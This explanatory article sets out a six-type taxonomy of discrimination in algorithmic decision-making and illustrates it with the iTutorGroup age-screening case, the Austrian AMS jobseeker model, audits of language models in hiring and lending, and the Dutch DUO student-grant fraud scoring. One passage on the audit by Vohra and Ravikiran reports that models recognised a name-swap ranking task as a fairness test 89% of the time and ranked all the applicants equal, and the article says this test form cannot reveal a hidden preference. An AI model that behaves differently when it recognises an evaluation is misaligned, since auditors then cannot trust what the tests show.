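# Six types of discrimination in algorithmic decision-making: direct, indirect, systemic, statistical, explainable and unexplainable

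## Where the six types come from

Discrimination is the unjustified treatment of people according to the group they belong to instead of their own merits. Banks, employers, courts and police forces now use computer models to make, or help make, many decisions about people, and a model can discriminate even when nobody who built it meant any harm. Researchers in machine learning, which derives decision rules from data, have classified the ways this happens. One widely used list, from a 2019 survey, has six types: direct, indirect, systemic, statistical, explainable and unexplainable discrimination.

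### How a model comes to decide

A bank that uses a model to decide on loans, for example, starts with records of past applicants. Each record contains facts about the person (income, credit history, employment status), called inputs, and an outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid or whether a loan officer approved the loan. A training algorithm fits a rule, called the model, that reproduces the recorded outcomes from the inputs as closely as it can. For a new applicant, the model turns the person's inputs into a score, such as an estimated 0.71 probability of repayment, and the bank compares the score with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.65, this applicant gets the loan.

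Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, argues that discrimination occurs in the model, not in the algorithm that produced it, because only the model is used to make decisions about people. The source is usually the training data, which may be incomplete or contain prejudiced decisions by earlier loan officers, and the model learns those patterns. A model applies one rule to everybody, whereas a human officer decides case by case, so a fault in the rule affects more people and does so more consistently. Žliobaitė adds that discrimination can occur only where one outcome is better than another, as a loan is better than no loan and 3% interest is better than 5%.

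A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex, race, age or disability, that the law forbids as a basis for adverse decisions in a given setting. Together, US housing and credit laws also cover colour, national origin, religion, family status, marital status and the receipt of public assistance. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. The usual example is the postcode. Where people of different races live in different districts, a model can infer a good deal about a person's race from their postcode, even if race is not one of its inputs.

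The simplest measure of a difference between groups is the acceptance gap, the share of one group that gets the favourable decision minus the share of the other group that gets it:

P(+ | group 1) − P(+ | group 2)

Here "+" stands for the favourable decision. If the bank approves 60 of every 100 applicants from group 1 and 45 of every 100 from group 2, the gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. Žliobaitė calls this gap the mean difference and found that it was the most popular measure in the early work on the subject. It uses no information about the applicants except their group. A gap of 0.15 could therefore come from a rule that deducts points for race, a rule that relies on postcodes, a difference in incomes, or some mixture of these, and much of the vocabulary of discrimination exists to distinguish such cases.

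### The list of six

Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), computer scientists at the University of Southern California, gave the list in the first version of *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*. They numbered the types one to six:

1. Direct discrimination happens when a person's protected attribute explicitly leads to a worse outcome.
2. Indirect discrimination happens when a decision appears to rest on neutral inputs, such as a postcode, but still treats a protected group unjustly because of what those inputs carry over from the protected attribute.
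3. Systemic discrimination consists of policies, customs or behaviours in the culture or structure of an organisation that may perpetuate discrimination against some groups.
4. Statistical discrimination happens when a decision-maker judges an individual by the average of that individual's group, usually because the quality that matters is hard to observe.
5. Explainable discrimination is a difference between groups that some other attribute justifies. The survey's example is an income difference between men and women in a census dataset, which it puts down to hours worked.
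6. Unexplainable discrimination is a difference without such a justification, which the survey therefore counts as illegal.

The survey's six types come from four sources written for different purposes, none of which was to divide discrimination this way. For direct and indirect discrimination, the survey cites a paper by Zhang, Wu and Wu, who analyse discrimination with causal diagrams. For systemic discrimination, it cites the compliance manual of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work. For statistical discrimination, it cites the economist Edmund Phelps, and for explainable and unexplainable discrimination, it cites a data-mining paper by Kamiran and Žliobaitė.

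The sources draw on older fields. The first two types, direct and indirect discrimination, come from law. European Union directives prohibit both, and *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) traces indirect discrimination to the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power. According to Romei and Ruggieri's *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (2013), the employer in that case asked for a high-school diploma for unskilled work that required no literacy, which shut out most black applicants. US lawyers call the two types disparate treatment and disparate impact.

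Statistical discrimination comes from economics, where Phelps and Kenneth Arrow used it in the early 1970s to explain unequal outcomes without assuming that employers are prejudiced. Systemic discrimination comes from sociology and the practice of enforcement agencies. Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate it with a 2012 study by Rivera, who found that employers strongly preferred competent candidates who resembled them culturally and shared their hobbies. The explainable and unexplainable types come from data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets. Researchers in that field drew the distinction because they wanted to remove from the training data only the part of a gap between groups that had no acceptable explanation.

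These fields never fully agreed on terms. Romei and Ruggieri give "systematic discrimination" as another name for direct discrimination, while Žliobaitė gives "structural discrimination" as another name for indirect discrimination. The list of six treats systemic discrimination as a type separate from both direct and indirect, so readers moving between these texts have to check how each one uses the terms.

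### What the revision changed

Mehrabi and colleagues later rearranged the list, dropping the numbering from one to six but keeping nearly the same definitions. The revised survey begins with explainable and unexplainable discrimination. Mehrabi and colleagues then write that "Unexplainable discrimination consists of direct and indirect discrimination", which makes the first two types of the old list subtypes of the sixth. Systemic and statistical discrimination move to a separate heading, "Sources of Discrimination". *ACM Computing Surveys* published the survey in 2021.

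The revision also moved discrimination from the chapter on fairness to the chapter on bias and distinguished it from bias. It describes discrimination as unfairness that comes from human prejudice and stereotyping based on sensitive attributes, whether intentional or not, and bias as unfairness that comes from how people collect, sample and measure data. Mehrabi and colleagues concede that bias can also come from prejudice, but defend the split as the more intuitive way to organise the existing research.

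The distinction between bias and discrimination is hard to maintain. One of the survey's examples of bias is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS used earlier arrests, including those of friends and family, as a measure of how risky a person is. The survey classifies this as "measurement bias" because police watch minority communities more closely, so arrests overstate how dangerous their members are. But the arrest count also fits the survey's description of indirect discrimination, because it is a seemingly neutral input that carries information about race.

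Statistical discrimination fits even less well. Žliobaitė, following Arrow, describes it as inequality that arises when decision-makers are rational and free of prejudice. If discrimination requires prejudice or stereotyping, then either statistical discrimination is not discrimination, or "stereotyping" must include any use of an accurate average. Other surveys use different categories. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) classes differences in outcome that some factor can reasonably account for as "acceptable" or "explainable" bias, which is nearly the same as what Mehrabi and colleagues call explainable discrimination. It seems safest to treat the choice between "bias" and "discrimination" as a convention, and to ask what happened in each case.

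### Three questions, not six boxes

The revision moved systemic and statistical discrimination under "sources", which reflects that these two labels serve a different purpose from the others. In fact, the six labels are used to answer three separate questions.

| Question | Labels that answer it | What one has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| What does the decision rule use? | Direct, indirect | The model's inputs and their effect on the score |
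| Where does the difference between the groups come from? | Systemic, statistical | The history of the institution and its data, and the reasoning behind the decision |
| Is the difference justified? | Explainable, unexplainable | Which reasons someone has ruled acceptable |

In 2013, Romei and Ruggieri had already separated the legal forms of discrimination from its causes. Under one heading, they treat direct and indirect discrimination as legal forms and discuss the justifications that the law accepts. A separate section sorts the causes by what the decision-maker knows. A decision-maker with no information about the individual or the group discriminates out of prejudice. One who knows something about the group's average but nothing about the individual discriminates through what Romei and Ruggieri call statistical thinking. One who knows about the individual, but not about the effects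 of the decision, discriminates unintentionally.

Their examples of justification don't fit the revised arrangement, which makes direct and indirect discrimination subtypes of the unexplainable kind. A transport company that requires a truck-driving licence turns away more women than men, but its rule is neutral and has a good reason. A film company that advertises for a man to play a male character uses sex openly, also for a good reason. A rule can therefore use the protected attribute, or a stand-in for it, with or without a justification.

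The arrangement is defensible. Romei and Ruggieri define discrimination as unjustified, and write that a valid reason "overcomes" the charge. The truck company does not discriminate under that definition, so nothing is missing. But the definition creates a practical problem for auditors. An auditor can check whether a model uses sex as an input before anyone has argued about whether it should. If "direct" already means "direct and unjustified", the auditor has to settle that argument before calling the model's use of sex "direct" discrimination.

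The labels within one question also leave out some possible answers. The six types include no label for plain dislike of a group, the most obvious origin of unequal treatment. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025), a paper on social networks and inequality, says that economists and sociologists usually distinguish statistical discrimination from "taste-based" discrimination, a term it traces to Gary Becker's work of 1957. The paper adds that the two can occur together. When one group shuts another out, the excluded group has less reason to invest in skills, and low expectations of its skills then come true.

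The bank's gap of 0.15 could arise even if race were not among the model's inputs. The model might use postcodes and give lower scores to applicants from districts where borrowers have defaulted more often. If most residents of those districts belong to group 2, the gap is indirect, because it comes from a neutral input. It is also statistical, because each applicant's score depends partly on the neighbours' average default rate. If the districts are poor because banks refused for decades to lend there, the gap is systemic as well.

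The part of the 0.15 that the postcode accounts for is explainable if a regulator decides that the district is an acceptable reason for charging more or refusing a loan, and unexplainable otherwise. The regulator's decision can therefore change the classification without any change to the model, the data or the applicants.

### How the flat list spread

On 20 February 2020, before the revision appeared, the special interest group on AI of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, published the blog post *Discrimination and Bias* (Faruqe, 2020). The post follows the survey's original numbering of the six types, quotes its definitions and adds examples. Its example of systemic discrimination is nursing, where nurses are customarily expected to be women and employers pass over qualified men. Its example of statistical discrimination is racial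 profiling, in which police pull over minority drivers more often than white ones.

*Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (Cheng, Varshney and Liu, 2021) presents the list as settled fact. It states that "There are six types of discrimination", cites the 2019 survey, and defines all six in a few lines. After the first four types, it says that "we further have" explainable and unexplainable discrimination, depending on whether the differences can be justified. This describes a second way of sorting the same cases, but the paper still counts six types.

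Faruqe's post classifies racial profiling only as statistical discrimination, so a reader can miss that it also fits other types. An officer who stops a driver because of a belief about the average member of the driver's race is discriminating statistically. The stop is also direct discrimination, because the officer uses race itself to decide whom to stop, and it is unexplainable discrimination unless someone can justify it.

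## Direct discrimination: when the protected attribute itself changes the decision

A protected attribute can directly change an automated decision in three ways. A programmer can write the attribute into a rule, a training algorithm can give it a weight, or a language model can pick it up from a name or a stated identity in an application.

Definitions differ on what role the protected attribute must play in the decision. In *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination*, Criado, Ferrer and Such (2020) say a model discriminates explicitly if a protected attribute is among its inputs, unless an exception applies, as when a school considers religion in hiring a religion teacher. They also recognise implicit direct discrimination, such as when a company stops refusing women with young children and instead refuses anyone with a recent career break, which excludes many of the same women.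 Under Mehrabi and colleagues' definitions, the second policy would be indirect discrimination because a career break is a neutral input.

### A rule written by hand

iTutorGroup, a group of companies that sold online English lessons to students in China, hired tutors in the United States. Applicants had to enter their date of birth. According to the EEOC (2023), which sued the companies, iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and in this way turned away more than 200 qualified applicants.

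The alleged rule uses two protected attributes, age and sex. Between 55 and 59, sex alone decides the outcome, so a woman of 57 fails and a man of 57 passes. Applicants of either sex pass at 40 and fail at 62. The lawsuit relied only on the federal law against age discrimination.

One applicant exposed the rule without seeing any code. According to Clearinghouse's summary of the court record, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a woman over 55 applied with her real birth date and got an automatic rejection, then applied again with a later birth date and got an interview.

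The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the software worked as alleged. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), iTutorGroup denied all the allegations and argued that its tutors were contractors, whom the age law doesn't protect, but it agreed to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants. The company had already stopped hiring in the United States. If it starts again, the decree bars it from screening applicants by age or sex and from asking for their birth dates before making an offer.

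Many news reports called this the agency's first case about artificial intelligence in hiring, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, argues that comparing a known birth date with a cut-off doesn't require machine learning. That seems right, and such a simple rule is unusually easy to prove because anyone with access to the code could find the two ages in it.

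### A weight the model learned

In a trained model, nobody has to decide that women should score lower. The Austrian public employment service, the AMS, commissioned a model to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, the developer's documentation, give one version as an equation with a constant and 22 weights. In shortened form:

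z = 0.10 − 0.14 (woman) − 0.15 (care duties) − 0.70 (aged 50 or over) + 0.28 (apprenticeship) + …

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The "chance" is the probability of at least 90 days in unsubsidised work within seven months. Each term is added only if it applies to the person. For an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling, a service job and a steady work record, no term applies, so z is 0.10 and the chance is 52%. For an otherwise identical woman, z falls to −0.04 and the chance to 49%. The model applies the care-duties term only to women, so care duties lower her chance to 45% but leave the man's at 52%.

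The developers obtained the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for fitting such an equation to past records. The −0.14 means that women in those records found work less often than men who matched them on the other inputs. Employers' prejudice could produce that pattern, as could differences between the men and women that the service didn't record. The weight lowers each woman's score based on the average outcome for women, so this is also statistical discrimination.

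*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that the AMS defended the model as a picture of the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The AMS president justified the women-only term for care duties by saying that these duties barely affected men's prospects in the data. Allhutter and colleagues argue that the model reflects its designers' choice of data, attributes and methods, and is not a neutral record of the market.

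A lower score could sometimes lead to a better decision. The AMS planned to sort people into three groups: high chances (above 66%), low chances (below 25% on a separate two-year forecast) and a medium group with everyone else. It planned to spend most of the money for training and other support on the medium group. If the young man from the example also had one short spell of unemployment in the previous four years, which carries a weight of +0.65, his chance would be 68% and he would be in the high group. A woman with the same file would score 65%, fall into the medium group and qualify for more help than he would. Near the lower cut-off, the effect would reverse if the two-year forecast also gave women lower scores, because some would drop into the low group and lose support.

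The model never went into regular use. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) reports that the AMS piloted it briefly in autumn 2018 and planned a national launch for early 2021. Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS because its advisers kept the final say over each case. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) takes the ruling to support "continued use" of the tool, but the AMS had to delete everything in autumn 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out a revival, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The litigation was about data protection and profiling, so it didn't settle whether the weight for women was unlawful.

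### The attribute-swap test

Reading off a weight works only for simple models. Another version of the Austrian model combined sex with age, education and other inputs, so that the effect of being a woman varied from one profile to the next. The general method is the attribute-swap test: take a file, change the protected attribute and nothing else, and run the model again. For a person whose other inputs are x, the effect of sex is

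f(x, woman) − f(x, man)

where f is the model's score or decision. The average over many files gives the effect for the model as a whole. An auditor needs to be able to submit files, but needs neither the code nor the training data. The iTutorGroup applicant ran the test on herself when she changed her birth date.

The result of the test depends on which files the auditor chooses. An auditor who swapped the sex of 30-year-old applicants to iTutorGroup would have found no effect, because the alleged rule treats men and women differently only between 55 and 59. It can also be unclear what "nothing else" covers. In the Austrian model, swapping sex changes the score by about 3 percentage points for people without care duties and about 7 for people with them, because the swap then removes the second deduction as well as the first.

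A swap test can find effects that the acceptance gap does not show. Criado and colleagues call the use of a protected attribute "inconsequential" if the groups' rates of favourable outcomes stay within a permitted ratio. But a model could reject 50 women because they are women and accept 50 other women for the same reason, and the acceptance gap would not change. A swap test would show all 100 changed decisions if the auditor counts individual decisions as well as the average.

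Swapping only the protected attribute does not detect discrimination that works through other inputs. If a model uses postcode in place of race, swapping race does not change the postcode, so the difference in output is zero even where the model reproduces past discrimination through postcode (the redlining effect).

### Names and stated identities in language models

A language model takes in the whole application as text, including the applicant's name and any statement of race or sex. It has no single weight for race that an auditor could look up, so audits depend on the swap test. Economists had already used this test on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

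Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of experiment on 14 language models. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but different names. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. To compare men and women, they used 48,048 pairs and 13 of the models. The table gives the gaps in callback rates for four models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white or male names.

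| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | no clear gap | no clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, meant to make models behave acceptably, first overcorrected the bias in the original text data and then moved towards neutrality. They didn't test this by varying the training, and they had only one older model for comparison.

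Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field they took 12 applications and put each under 40 names chosen to signal race and sex. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Black-sounding names got ratings about 0.05 points higher than white-sounding ones, but this difference was not significant after the correction. In the rankings, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any measured difference by race or sex.

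The two audits conflict less than they appear to. Both included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled five models, so a preference in one could disappear in the average, and they used far fewer distinct applications. When they planted artificial disparities in some of the rankings to test their method, it detected the large ones well but the small ones unreliably. Neither audit supports the claim that current models generally mark down Black applicants because of their names, though small gaps in either direction remain likely in some models.

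The direction of discrimination can also depend on what the model is deciding. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, and rated her better qualified. The same models recommended lower pay for her, in some cases around 89 cents for each dollar offered to the man, which an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed.

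*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) stated the applicant's race in a simulated mortgage application and asked language models for an interest rate. Two Llama 3.1 models and Mistral v0.3 gave racial differences of at least 13.1 basis points (0.131 percentage points), the raw gap Popick (2022) found. With a shorter prompt, Command R favoured Black applicants by much more than that.

Names can also affect a step before the decision. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, added deposits to a bank statement, varied the payer's name, and asked which deposits might have come from abroad. Across seven models, deposits from English names were flagged as possibly foreign in only 15.7% of cases, and the paper describes the bias by the name's language as extreme. Models from Chinese companies were similarly biased when the names were Chinese. An applicant with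 relatives called Wang could therefore face extra questions about the source of their money, even if the final decision did not consider names.

### What a changed name leaves uncertain

Changing an applicant's name is a poor way to isolate the effect of race because names carry other information too. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the names they used are also associated with social class, which their design can't separate from race. If a model marks down an applicant because their name suggests a poor family, the audit records this as an effect of race. First names can also suggest a person's age because they go in and out of fashion. Gao and colleagues reduced that problem by giving both applicants in a pair the same stated age, but there is no comparable fix for class. An audit can also miss an effect of race. If a model doesn't associate a name with any race, finding no effect is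 little evidence of how it would treat an applicant whose race it knew.

Stating race outright removes this ambiguity but makes the purpose of the test more obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank applications that differed only in the name, and the models ranked them all equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, but this form of the test can't reveal one. For their main ranking results, Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across them.

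The average gap also understates how often the two decisions in a pair differed. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the white-named applicant got a callback in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant did in 443, which produces a gap of 2.12 points. But the decisions differed in all 1,396 of those pairs, or 5.8% of the total. For Llama-3.1-8B, they differed in 3,643 pairs, about 15%, although the gap was only 3 points. Some of this may be noise, since models can give different answers to the same request even at settings meant to prevent it. But a person who loses an interview because of their name has the same complaint whichever group does better overall.

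Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern when models summarise résumés for someone else to judge. In nearly a million summaries by four models, the facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the evaluative wording shifted slightly, mostly in the extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from these summaries, the shifts made its decisions unstable in both directions rather than consistently worse for one group. An audit that reports only the average gap could miss this.

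### Deleting the attribute or using it

The simplest remedy is to withhold the attribute. A model can't weight an input it never receives, and a company that doesn't know an applicant's birth date can't reject them for it, which is presumably why the iTutorGroup decree bans asking for birth dates. Withholding the attribute can also be defended on principle, since Criado and colleagues suggest that considering disability in university admissions may be immoral even if it hardly affects who gets in.

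Leaving out sensitive information is generally not enough to prevent discrimination, and without the information nobody can check for it, as Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fair Enough?*. They imagine a team that builds a system for ranking job applicants and takes care over sex and nationality, until the boss notices that the team doesn't know how the system treats people of different religions or political views. The EU's AI Act allows developers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An organisation can therefore keep the attribute for audits while excluding it from the model.

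The other weakness is that the remaining data often reveals the attribute after someone deletes the field. If the AMS had removed sex from its model but kept the care-duties term, that deduction would still have applied only to women. Removing such clues from text is even harder. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work on nine models in which the wording of résumés still revealed applicants' identity after identifying details were removed.

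A stronger objection is that deleting the protected attribute can make predictions less accurate for the people it should protect. Suppose that women and men with otherwise identical files have different chances of finding work. A model that doesn't use sex as an input gives both the same estimate, which is too high for one and too low for the other. In the Austrian equation, which includes sex, the woman with one spell of unemployment scores 65% and qualifies for the better-funded medium group. Without sex in the equation, she and the matching man would share a score of about 65% to 68%. If that score were above 66%, she would lose the support because the model had overstated her chances.

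Whether a more accurate score helps a woman depends on how the institution uses it. The AMS planned to spend more on people with middling chances of finding work than on people with good chances, so a lower score could get her help. A bank refuses loans to people with low scores, so an accurate but lower score would lose her the loan. If women repaid more reliably than men with the same file, a model that ignored sex would underrate them, and a more accurate score would help them get loans.

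The young man with the same record gets less support because he is a man, which is direct discrimination against him. Criado and colleagues would permit using a protected attribute, for example to recruit more people from a group that has faced discrimination, as long as this does not put any group at a disproportionate disadvantage. An auditor applying that condition to the Austrian model would have to check each cut-off separately, because a negative weight could bring women more support at the 66% cut-off but take support away at the 25% cut-off.

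## Indirect discrimination: when neutral inputs stand in for a protected attribute

Indirect discrimination, which the attribute-swap test does not detect, is older than computer models. The best-known case is redlining, in which US banks refused loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods. Race was not a formal criterion, but as Žliobaitė explains, the excluded neighbourhoods had a much larger non-white population than average. The banks refused neighbours of all races alike, but the policy harmed non-white people more because they were more likely to live there. The name comes from 1930s maps on which a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, coloured the districts it rated riskiest in red. The redlining effect, in which a model reproduces past discrimination through a proxy, is named after the banks' practice.

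Indirect discrimination can also happen without a proxy in this sense. Žliobaitė gives the example of a club that accepts only a driving licence as proof of identity, which shuts out visually impaired people because they can't get one. In trained models, though, indirect discrimination usually comes from proxies.

### A gap that survives deletion

Suppose a town has two groups, A and B, with 1,000 people each, and two districts, North and South. In group A, 800 people live in the North and 200 in the South. In group B, 200 live in the North and 800 in the South. Everyone applies for a loan. In the past, the bank's loan officers approved 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, in both districts. The bank now deletes group membership from its records and trains a model that uses only the district.

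| Past approvals | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 |
| Group B | 80 of 200 | 320 of 800 |
| Both groups | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |

The North had a higher approval rate only because the officers favoured group A and most of group A lived there. If the bank approves new applicants at each district's past rate, group A's approval rate is 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 44% = 53.6%, and group B's is 46.4%. Removing group membership from the inputs has cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 7.2.

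Some of the burden also shifts to members of group A who live in the South, whose chance of a loan falls from 60% to 44%, while the chance for members of group B in the North rises from 40% to 56%. The remaining gap is easy to overlook because group B's approval rate has risen from 67% to 87% of group A's, which is above the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb.

How much of the gap survives depends on how far apart the groups live. If a share s of each group lives in its own main district, then

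surviving gap = past gap × (2s − 1)²

Segregation is squared because it determines both how far the districts' past approval rates differ and how unequally that difference affects the two groups.

| Share of each group in its main district | Surviving gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.8 |
| 70% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 7.2 |
| 90% | 12.8 |
| 100% | 20 |

Adding proxies has a similar effect to increasing segregation, and several fairly weak proxies together can come close to restoring the deleted attribute. Suppose the records also show which of two schools each applicant attended, and that the schools divide the groups 80/20 as well, regardless of where people live. A Northerner has an 80% chance of belonging to group A, but a Northerner who also went to group A's usual school has a 94% chance. A model that approves people at the past rate for their combination of district and school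 leaves a gap of 10.6 points. With three such proxies the gap is 13.2 points, and with five it is 16.2.

These figures assume that the bank approves people at the past rates. Most lenders use a cut-off instead, which can make the gap much wider. If the bank approves every applicant whose score is above 50%, it approves everyone in the North and nobody in the South. It still makes 1,000 loans, but 800 now go to group A and 200 to group B. The gap is 60 percentage points, three times what it was when the loan officers discriminated openly.

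### Inputs that carry the group and inputs that predict the outcome

The district in this example is a pure proxy for group. Officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B in both districts, so once an applicant's group is known, the district adds no information about approval. Income may also differ between the groups, but it is usually not a pure proxy, because within each group people with higher incomes tend to repay more often. Both inputs can produce indirect discrimination, so calling a decision indirectly discriminatory doesn't show which kind of input was used.

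An auditor can tell whether an input is only a stand-in for the protected attribute by checking whether it still predicts the outcome within each group. This requires data on the protected attribute. Žliobaitė argues that the training algorithm also needs this data, because otherwise the model would avoid discrimination only by chance, but that the finished model should not use it.

The check also depends on whether the bank recorded loan officers' approvals or borrowers' repayments. If both groups repaid equally well in both districts, the district would help predict approvals but not repayments, so including it would not improve a model trained on repayments.

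Deleting every input that correlates with the protected attribute would remove the proxies, but it would also make the decisions less accurate. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) uses a causal diagram in which the protected attribute affects a person's creditworthiness, creditworthiness affects income and credit history, and the model bases its decision on those. Removing the attribute from the inputs eliminates its direct effect on the decision but not its indirect effect through income and credit history. Lam's most extreme remedy also stops the data from affecting the decision, leaving a lottery or a fixed rule that gives everyone the same answer. Approval rates are then equal for every combination of race, sex and religion, but the bank can no longer distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

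A second set of 2,000 applicants has 1,000 people from each group. In group A, 600 people have high incomes, compared with 400 in group B. In both groups, 90% of people with high incomes repay and 60% of people with low incomes do. If a bank with money for 1,000 loans lends to everyone with a high income, it will have 100 defaults and an acceptance gap of 20 percentage points. If it removes income from its data and chooses borrowers at random, the gap disappears and defaults rise to 250.

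Group B gets 500 loans under the lottery instead of 400, but 200 of its 400 high-income applicants lose theirs. Its low-income members get 300 loans, and about 120 of those borrowers will default, which harms them as well as the bank. Deleting a pure proxy causes none of these harms. In practice most inputs fall in between, and Žliobaitė calls it very challenging to establish how large a difference between neighbourhoods the legitimate inputs justify.

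### The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, scored students to decide whom to check for fraud. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some claimed it while still living at home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, published the scoring rule, which people had written by hand:

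risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students received more points the younger they were and the closer they lived to their parents. The adjustment, which was often zero, depended on discrepancies in the records of a student's age and on how long the student had lived away from home. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

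A 22-year-old who lived 7 kilometres from home got 55 points. With an adjustment of zero, this gave a score of 66 (high risk) for a student at the lowest vocational level and 44 (medium risk) for a university student. If the vocational student had lived 30 kilometres from home, the score would have been only 24.

Ethnic origin was not an input. The case surfaced in 2023, when journalists asked lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO. According to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO then commissioned to investigate, 367 of those 376 students had a migration background. People who hire lawyers aren't a random sample, so the figure was a reason to investigate further but didn't measure the disparity among all students. That measurement used aggregate figures on students' origins from Statistics Netherlands, which didn't identify anyone.

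Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these figures to examine nearly 249,000 students who received the grant in 2014, of whom 22% had a non-European migration background (they or a parent had been born outside Europe). The profile was 2.0 times as likely to label students with this background high risk as students of Dutch origin. The main proxies were level of education and distance from the parents' home. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those at the lowest vocational levels but 13.2% of those at university. They also made up over 40% of students living within a kilometre of their parents but 11.1% of those living more than 50 kilometres away.

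Age partly offset the effect of the other two inputs. Students aged 25 to 50 were the most likely to have a non-European background, at 43.2%, but the profile gave older students lower scores. Removing age because it correlates with background, while keeping the other two inputs, would probably have widened the gap.

The 2019 data show how a single ratio can mislead. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get the high-risk label, with a ratio of 0.9. DUO often had no parental address for students who had themselves migrated, for example as refugees, and gave those students a score of zero. These zeros lowered the ratio for the whole group, even though the Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still over-represented in the high-risk categories, much as in 2014.

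DUO's staff then went through the profile's list by hand and chose whom to investigate, partly by following work instructions that excluded student housing from home visits. Among students in the same high-risk category in 2014, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin. Over the whole process, they were 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong. Algorithm Audit found no sign that the prejudice of individual officials caused the extra disparity, but did not investigate its source.

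Distance may have predicted fraud rather than only standing in for origin, since a student with an address 300 metres from home could easily still be sleeping there. But DUO had no evidence that it did. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the risk factors rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, according to the legal news service DataGuidance. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) adds that DUO never evaluated the system. Algorithm Audit couldn't determine whether misuse differed by origin, because DUO had checked too few students at random. Students with a non-European background accounted for many of the detected cases, but DUO had also investigated them far more often.

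The profile openly marked vocational students as riskier, which Amnesty International also regards as discrimination by social and economic position. On this view, education was both a proxy for ethnic origin and an unfair criterion in itself, so proving that it had no connection with ethnicity would not have cleared DUO.

Holstege and colleagues tried to find the disadvantaged students without using any data on origin, since many organisations have none. Their program repeatedly split the 2014 students into clusters, looking for ones with unusual rates of high-risk labels. It ended with three:

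| Cluster | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational students living close to their parents | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |

The match with ethnic origin is clear, but the test was easy. The program built its clusters from education, age and distance, which were also the main inputs to the score, so it was bound to find clusters with very different scores. The researchers saw the link to origin only after they added the national statistics. An organisation can use the method to decide where to look, but somebody still has to find out who the people in the cluster are.

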